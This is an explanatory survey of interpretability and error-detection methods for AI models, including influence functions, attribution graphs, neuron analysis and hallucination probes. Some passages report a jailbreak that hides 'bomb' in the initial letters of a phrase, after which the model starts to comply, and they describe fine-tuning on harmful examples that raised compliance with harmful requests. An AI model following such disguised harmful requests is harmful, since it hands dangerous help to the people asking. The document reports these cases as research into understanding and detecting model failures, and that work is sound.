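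Showing only a few examples creates a further problem, which Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied with three small language models. They measured how well a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients reproduces the gradient g of the output being explained:

score = 10 log₁₀ (average ‖g‖² / average ‖g − weighted average‖²).

A score above zero means the examples reproduce the gradient better than a vector of zeros would. These are the scores for sets of ten examples.

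| How the ten examples were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest influence, two methods | −22.9 and −22.3 |
| At random | −2.6 |
| Lowest influence, same two methods | −0.1 |
| Most words in common with the case | +22.2 |

The most influential examples scored far worse than random ones, probably in part because the scoring rule requires the weights to add up to 1. If g is 1 and the only selected example has a gradient of 10 in the same direction, the error is 9 and the score is −19. An example with a gradient of zero contains no information but would score higher, at 0. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the influence methods select examples with unusually large gradients, but weaker evidence that those examples are irrelevant.

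Schoenegger and Roth also trained each model for one more step on the selected examples to see whether its original output became more likely. Among sets that scored above zero, higher scores correlated with larger increases in likelihood (0.58). Across all sets, the correlation was only 0.09. They stress that relevant examples may still be an unfaithful explanation.

### Influence in language models

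Influence is harder to estimate for language models because they have billions of parameters. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impossible at that size, so researchers approximate it. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three approximations on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral.

Each model was fine-tuned on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with harmless examples. Each method was then tested on whether, for a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, it ranked one of the 20 harmful examples first. The comparison method selected the training example with the most similar representation.

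| Model | Harmful share of training data | Influence methods | Similar representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 93 to 95% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 0.1 to 7% | 98% |
| Mistral | 50% | 83 to 93% | 100% |
| Mistral | 8% | 10 to 21% | 96% |

Because 8 per cent of the data was harmful, picking an example at random would find a harmful one 8 per cent of the time, so the influence methods were no better than chance on Llama 2. In one case, the model had explained how to commit insider trading. One influence method attributed the answer to an example about recycling paper, and the other two attributed it to an explanation of linear regression. The similarity method found instructions for stealing somebody's identity.

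The harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group. Llama 2 complied with about 90 per cent of harmful requests after training on the mixture, but 0.5 per cent after training on harmless data alone. The experiment does not show that the most similar example contributed more than the other 19. Similarity worked here because the examples that caused the behaviour also resembled it, which was not true of example C in the least-squares model.

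Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test by training language models from scratch. For each grammatical pattern, they trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences containing that pattern. They kept test cases that only the first model got right, for example by preferring "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". This confirmed that the removed sentences had taught the pattern. They then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly, and did the same for facts such as the capital of Poland.

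On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The share containing it varied with the pattern, the size of the model and the influence method. These results are more encouraging than those of Li and colleagues, although the models learned from at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is very little by current standards.

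Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In 2025, Chang and colleagues reported that BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, was better than an influence method at finding text that states a fact.

A training passage that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from. Language models sometimes output facts that no passage in the training data states, perhaps by inferring them from related facts. A tool that matches an output to training text can show that the same words were in the data, which is useful for detecting copying. But a match doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that passage, especially if thousands of others say the same thing.

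Removing one passage can also have a smaller effect than retraining with a different random seed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets an influence score as the model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, not as a prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it. The evidence is stronger for groups of sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues in which removing the most influential sentences reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

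### Do examples help people to catch errors?

People tend to find examples persuasive, but more confidence in a prediction is an improvement only if the prediction is right. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which similar examples were more convincing than other kinds of explanation, and Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which examples gave users more confidence in a model's predictions than a list of contributing features did.

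*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether examples can expose a faulty model. In one experiment, the researchers added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of children below the age of puberty and trained a model to estimate age. The model learned to use the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85 per cent of the time.

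They then ranked the training images by influence. When the new X-ray had a tag, more of the top-ranked images had tags with the faulty model than with a normal one, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could confirm it. When the new X-ray had no tag, the number of top-ranked images from the correct class did not differ significantly between the two models, so an engineer who didn't know about the tag would have had no reason to worry.

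Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants that a model might rely on irrelevant signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
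|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Predictions and influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had not been warned, the training images lowered their median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but did the same for the normal model. The images made people more cautious without helping them tell the two models apart. Only one method in the study led people to reject a faulty model, and only when the researchers had warned them. That method measured how much the model relied on a concept chosen in advance.

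*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) reports a user study closer to the loan officer's task, because people judged single predictions rather than whole models as in the previous study. Similar training images helped them judge more accurately whether the classification of an ambiguous photograph was correct, but only when the software also highlighted the parts of the images that mattered. This fits the problem of the red, round objects, since highlighting shows the reader which similarity to look at.

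Nearest training examples still compare reasonably well with the alternatives. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues, which found that feature attributions were no more helpful to people on image tasks than the nearest training images.

### What the examples can reveal about an error

Training examples are more useful to an engineer who already knows that a prediction was wrong. They can expose a labelling mistake, for instance if the closest match to a misclassified fish is another fish labelled "dog". Koh and Liang tested this on spam detection by giving 10 per cent of the training emails the wrong label. They ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that email. Checking the emails in this order found the wrong labels faster than checking them at random or starting with those that had the highest loss.

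Examples can also reveal a gap in the training data. Koh and Liang used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. Before training the model, they removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 3 who had and 1 who had not. The model made many errors on other children. When they ranked the training patients by their influence on one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

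The problem would have been harder to see from the model's coefficients, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. A list of nearest neighbours might have included the same four children, or adults with similar test results, depending on the distance measure. A large distance to even the nearest example may also indicate a gap in the training data, although distance alone is a poor guide to whether a prediction is wrong.

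If the neighbours come from two classes, the model may not have learned to separate them. This probably happened in layer 15 of the network that Dong and colleagues studied. An engineer could collect more examples of both classes or check whether the labels distinguish them clearly.

Inspecting the training examples responsible for a prediction will not always reveal the problem. Koh and Liang changed training images of dogs and fish too slightly for a person to notice, then retrained the last layer of an image classifier. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, changing a single training image was enough to reverse the prediction.

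The bank can test its panel by changing the outcomes of the two defaulted loans to "repaid" in the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it still refuses the applicant. A single retraining could reverse a borderline decision by chance, so the bank should retrain several times with different random seeds, both with and without the change. If the model refuses the applicant equally often either way, those two defaults do not explain the decision, however much the borrowers resemble the applicant.

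## What does mechanistic interpretability explain that these statistics do not?

Retraining with changed labels can show whether two past loans affected a refusal. Mechanistic interpretability aims to find out how the trained model turns an applicant's details into a score.

### Two credit models with the same outputs

In the Shapley example, a high debt ratio and missed payments produced scores of 0.1 and 0.2 separately and 0.5 together. Let d be 1 for a high debt ratio and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 for missed payments and 0 otherwise. At least two small neural networks could produce these scores:

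penalty network: score = 0.1d + 0.2m + 0.2 × max(0, d + m − 1)

discount network: score = 0.3d + 0.2m − 0.2 × max(0, d − m).

The last term in each formula contains a hidden unit, a number that the network computes on the way to its output.

| High debt ratio | Missed payments | Score in both networks | Penalty unit | Discount unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
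| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty network adds 0.2 if the applicant has both a high debt ratio and missed payments. The discount network adds more for a high debt ratio, then subtracts 0.2 of that if the applicant has missed no payments. Their scores are always the same, and so are their Shapley values.

We can tell the networks apart by setting the hidden unit to zero, which researchers call ablation, and running the refused applicant through each one. The penalty network's score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, below the bank's limit of 0.4. The discount network's score doesn't change, because its unit was already zero.

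Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. If we patch the discount unit's value from an applicant who has only a high debt ratio into the refused applicant's run, the score falls to 0.3. The refusal therefore depended on the discount unit being inactive, which we would have missed by looking only at active units.

The difference between the networks could also affect later applicants. If the bank starts to record less serious problems as 0.5, an applicant with d = m = 0.5 gets 0.15 from the penalty network and 0.25 from the discount network. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the old inputs and outputs, because the networks agreed on all of them.

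### Tracing the steps in a language model

Large language models have too many units to write out like this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding some of the important steps. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Researchers use the method to look for internal features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. These differ from the input features on a drift dashboard. A circuit is a set of internal features, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. The method has four steps.

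1. **Find the internal features.** Researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what the model's layers compute while using only a few features at a time. A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, reproduces the activations themselves instead of the computation. The researchers then label each feature by reading texts that activate it.
2. **Trace their effects.** For one prompt, the software calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of these contributions.
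3. **Simplify the graph.** The software removes nodes with little effect on the output. People then group the remaining features that play similar roles.
4. **Test the account.** Researchers suppress or activate features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4. They contribute 2.0 and 1.2, or 3.2 in total. If the "Austin" feature needs at least 2 to become active, the graph predicts that suppressing "Texas" will switch it off.

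*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one test, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital, or memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model output answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of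 California.

### Why the model invented an answer

Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach to explain a wrong answer. They asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. But when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model responded that it could not confidently name one.

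To find out why the model declined in one case and not the other, the researchers first studied simpler questions about sport. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever someone asked the assistant a question. Unfamiliar names made these features more active. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered.

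Some of these "known" features were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers concluded that the model had recognised Karpathy's name and so did not decline to answer, even though it could not name one of his papers. They tested this explanation by changing the features directly.

| Question | Original answer | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport (unfamiliar name) | Declined | Activate "known" features | Named an apparently random sport |
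| Paper by Josh Batson | Declined | Activate "known" features | Invented an answer |
| Paper by Andrej Karpathy | Named a paper by other people | Suppress "known" features | Eventually declined |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gave an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unknown name" features | Did not decline |

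The first four results fit the account, but the last does not. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Such strong changes may disturb other parts of the model, so they meet Woodward's conditions for a clean intervention less well than changing one number in a loan application does.

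Independent work supports the main idea. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it can recall facts about an entity. Changing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

The Karpathy case at least partly answers the mechanism question, because it identifies internal components and tests them by intervention. It also explains why the model gave a false answer instead of declining, which is one version of the error question. The "known" features were active for Karpathy but not for Batson, and suppressing them removed the false answer. Peter Lipton's account of contrastive explanation requires this kind of difference.

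Mechanistic interpretability doesn't explain every aspect of the error. Suppressing the features made the model decline to answer, but did not make it name a paper that Karpathy had written. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model chose the ImageNet paper because both the paper and Karpathy are associated with deep learning. This is plausible, but their interventions tested only why the model answered at all.

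These features being active also does not show that an answer is wrong, since they were even more active when the model correctly said that Jordan played basketball. The researchers knew the Karpathy answer was wrong because they knew who had written the paper.

An anomaly score would probably have misled here. Batson is the less familiar name, so a detector of unusual inputs would be more likely to flag the Batson question, which the model handled well. The nearest training examples might have included texts about Karpathy and the ImageNet paper, which could help explain why the model chose that title, but not why it failed to decline.

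A graph can also help rule out a plausible explanation of an error. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of a phrase and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to comply before it stopped. The graph showed separate routes producing the letters, with no sign that the model had combined them into the idea of a bomb before writing the word. This finding counts against the guess that the model recognised the dangerous word and answered anyway, and it fits the model's roughly 10 per cent chance of producing misspellings such as "BOMBO".

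### How often the method works

The researchers selected these cases from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An operator who needs an explanation for a particular output would therefore probably not get a useful one.

One reason is that the transcoder is an imperfect copy. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest runs, its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for an 18-layer research model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the corresponding parts of the research model with the transcoder, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly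 but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

To build an attribution graph for a prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding back what it got wrong on that prompt. Its output then matches the original model's exactly, but these corrections, called "error nodes", have no interpretation. In one representative graph, about 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt through interpretable features, and the other 39 per cent came from error nodes.

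Error nodes can be most common on unusual inputs, where an operator most needs help. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capitalisation of a request for malicious software, and the model refused it. Nearly every node for the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal back to its source. They think there were so many error nodes because the prompt was so unlike the transcoder's training data. An applicant who is more unusual than 99 per cent of the reference cases could cause the same problem.

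A copy can match the original's output without working in the same way. The researchers tested this by ablating one feature and measuring the effect on others. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, which is good enough for choosing what to test next. But when they made the same change in the copy and the original, the differences between the effects grew considerably from layer to layer.

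Arithmetic shows how rough the predictions can be. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

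The design of the transcoder can also change the circuit that researchers find. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can directly affect all later layers, making the graphs shorter and easier to read. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The transcoder still matches the model's behaviour, but its circuit is wrong. The penalty that keeps the number of active features low can encourage this error. In the Dallas example, such an error would make a two-step calculation look like a memorised link, so the swap with California is better evidence than the graph alone.

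Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text, causes a different problem because the method treats the pattern of movement as fixed. When the model correctly chose answer B, 1945, for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model output "B" because it had picked up information from that option, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

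Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, such as the discount unit in the credit example. To explain the Karpathy answer, the researchers had to know about the suppressed "can't answer" features, which they found by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. Without a suitable comparison, it would be hard to find the relevant inactive feature among 30 million.

### Labour and access

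In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Much of that work is interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that made it output that word. No feature was active for all twelve, so a person would have to recognise that several narrower features had the same effect.

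Software has made graphs easier to produce, but people still do some of the interpretation. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that process both images and text, human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. At three hours a case, explaining 100 refused loan applications would take 300 hours, and many of the graphs might not be useful.

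The method also requires access to the model's internal activations and weights. Anthropic's researchers could study Claude because the company owns it. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announces tools that other people can use on popular models with public weights. The supported models listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, include small ones such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. A bank that sends applications to a supplier and gets back only a score cannot trace the supplier's model, but it can still calculate shift scores for the applications it sends.

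Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results in practical tests. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best then available into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Ameisen and colleagues list poor performance at classifying text and steering models among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders. A simpler method may do just as well if the aim is only to detect or change a behaviour.

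### Can researchers read the neurons directly?

Many of these problems arise because researchers study a copy of the model. They turned to copies because individual neurons, the model's own hidden units, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

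In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the language model Qwen3-32B and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included.

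*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it made the model more likely to output "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

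*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

That accuracy would be less impressive for searching ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active in 1 passage out of 100, and predictions based on its description are right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron is active. A search of 10,000 passages would then find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also pick out 495 that don't, so only 16 per cent of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron.

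Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero in the model's specialised parts, known as experts. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that each prediction depends mostly on a small share of neurons.

In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, which concerns what each neuron does, but it means that a person could understand every neuron in a large model and still be unable to follow a single prediction in full.

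Shone and Dunlap similarly found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Ablating one neuron at a time could therefore miss the cause.

Reading neurons directly would remove the transcoder's errors and the need to train it, but practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

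Other researchers are working on faster ways to read a model's internal state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words at each stage of its processing. In preliminary tests, an improved version described in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But Gurnee and colleagues say that these concepts sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Researchers also still need to intervene on a concept they find inside the model to establish that it affected the answer.

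### Causes outside the model

Even a complete circuit would leave some errors unexplained, because their causes are outside the model. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston after Claude 3.5 Haiku finished training. Internally, the model would still go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but its answer would now be wrong.

This applies to any model whose parameters stay fixed. Apart from deliberate randomness, the same input always produces the same internal activations. In the recession example, the team could not discover by inspecting the credit model that applicants with a high debt ratio have become more likely to default. They would need labels from after the recession and a method such as DISDE or SGShift.

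A circuit also starts from the recorded input, whether or not the record is right. If a faulty sensor reports 35 degrees on a cold day, a circuit could show how that reading raised a forecast of electricity use, but the circuit would be the same on a day that really was hot. A shift score for the sensor, or a comparison with nearby sensors, is much better evidence of the fault.

A team could look for such changes inside the model by comparing its activations on thousands of cases with its activations on the reference data. But this would be a shift statistic applied to representations, so it would respond to harmless changes too, as the distance detectors do.

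## Which signals best tell whether to trust a single output?

An operator does not always need to know why an output is wrong. The loan officer could send doubtful refusals to a colleague for review without learning how the model produced them. A signal can predict errors without explaining them. If a chatbot makes most of its mistakes in long answers, length predicts errors, even though shortening a wrong answer would not correct it.

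Researchers usually measure failure detection by AUROC, which here reflects how well a signal ranks wrong outputs above correct ones. An operator may care more about accuracy after rejection, which is the accuracy of the outputs that remain after a fixed share is discarded, starting with the most suspect.

Two signals with the same AUROC can differ greatly on this second measure. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. Signal A perfectly separates half of the wrong answers from the correct ones but ranks the other half at random among them. Signal B perfectly separates half of the correct answers from the wrong ones but ranks the other half at random among them. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

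| Share rejected | Accuracy with signal A | Accuracy with signal B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| 60% | 88.9% | 100% |

A is the better choice for a team that can review only a tenth of its outputs, and B for one that wants to automate only the safest 40 per cent.

### Output confidence and internal probes

Output confidence takes the least extra computation of any signal for a language model, because the model already computes a probability for each token it produces. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether an answer is wrong. Using a probe requires access to those activations, and training it also requires answers labelled right or wrong.

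*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with probes in seven models on 500 trivia questions. Confidence had the higher AUROC for all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the researchers reported each probe at its best layer and text position. These are four of the seven models.

| Model | Correct answers | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
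| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 13% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 44% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, got the opposite result. They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations, using examples labelled by a stronger model with web search. They compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. For the adapted probe, they also trained small changes to the model itself.

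| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Simple probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers (not in training) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The amount of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Roy and colleagues trained each probe on about 400 labelled answers, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000. The type of answer may matter too. In a long answer, a model can spread probability over several ways of wording a correct statement, which lowers its confidence in the one it writes. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy (0.94) slightly beat the simple probe (0.92).

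Even the best probe is too unreliable for deciding whether to accept a single important answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine entities in long answers, it caught 72 per cent of the invented ones. The labels were also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia text, their labelling system found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

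Obeso and colleagues also tried something close to rejection, stopping an answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Without this, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 per cent of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping answers raised accuracy on the remaining questions, but reducing invented answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

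Unlike confidence, a probe can give a warning before the model writes anything, but this early warning is weak. Roy and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.66 at that point for Pythia-1.4B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

An operator who sees only a model's text can ask the model how confident it is, or sample several answers and check whether they agree. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), asking adds little computation, while sampling ten answers takes ten times as much as sampling one. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 such methods and found that none was best in every setting. The choice can also depend on whether false alarms or missed errors matter more. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) studied models that choose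 and call software tools. Checking agreement between samples gave fewer false alarms and higher overall accuracy, but a classifier on internal activations caught more of the bad calls.

### What a probe has learned

A detector can score well by recognising the type of task instead of the error. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. Llama-2-7B invented content in 86 per cent of its responses when turning structured data into prose, compared with 52 per cent when answering questions and 46 per cent when summarising.

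A rule that flags every data-to-prose response and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal attention, scored 0.73 to 0.75. Within single tasks, one version scored only 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64. The detector's score therefore adds little once we know the task, or in Salmon's terms, the task largely screens off the score.

Such a detector performs about as well as chance when the tasks change. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another question-answering dataset, where the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Benchmarks can provide other shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that a popular benchmark, HaluEval, puts the correct and invented answers in the same prompt, so a detector can succeed by comparing their wording.

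Probes can even mistake true statements for false ones, and the reverse, when the type of statement changes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, which means they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on, but one trained on an unusual type of lying scored about 0.28 on other types. Training on all the types together worked well on all of them. Smaller changes do less damage, and *HACK* (2025) found that probes lost less than 5 per cent of their performance when only the prompt setting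 changed.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove the shortcuts from the training data. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was accurate, as "False" is after a wrong answer. Correct answers appear equally often with each word, and so do wrong answers, so the probe can't rely on answer length or the added word alone. It has to combine the word with some internal sign of whether the answer is right.

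They trained these probes on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and compared the probes with ordinary ones. To avoid the problem with HaluEval, they used only its questions and had the models write their own answers. PopQA consists of questions about obscure people and things.

| Questions | Balanced labels | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.69 to 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
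| HaluEval (new) | 0.68 to 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| PopQA (new) | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.54 to 0.64 |

The balanced probes did better in five of the six tests on new questions, although the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models. We would expect this pattern if the ordinary probes had been using shortcuts. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different points in the text, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The gains are small, and an AUROC of 0.57 is barely better than guessing.

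None of this establishes that a probe can explain an error. To test whether their probes had found a cause, Roy and colleagues pushed the models' activations along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and no wrong answer became correct. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a push at one layer and one position may have been too crude. The test was also demanding, because making a model's activations look more truthful cannot supply a fact it never learned. In the Karpathy case, suppressing the "known" features made the model decline to answer, which would have counted as a failure in Roy and colleagues' test.

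Stronger evidence comes from *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detected invented content in RAGTruth from the activations of a second model that read the text but did not write it. The probe scored 0.894 across all tasks combined and averaged 0.859 within tasks, so most of its success did not come from recognising the task. Obeso and colleagues similarly found that a probe on one model lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on text from other models. The second model's activations contain no record of how the first reached its answer, so these probes must be relying on the text. A probe on the model that wrote the answer could also be relying mostly on the text, even though its input is that model's activations.

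### Checking reasoning steps from their attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features contribute to an output, seem a better source of signals that also explain the model's behaviour. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B as it solved problems in written steps. They built a graph for each step and summarised it in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they affected the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

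| Task | Best of five output-based scores | Best of two probes | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The graph classifier performed best in every comparison. The probes did surprisingly badly compared with those in other studies, so the classifier's lead over a well-trained probe is less certain than it appears from the table.

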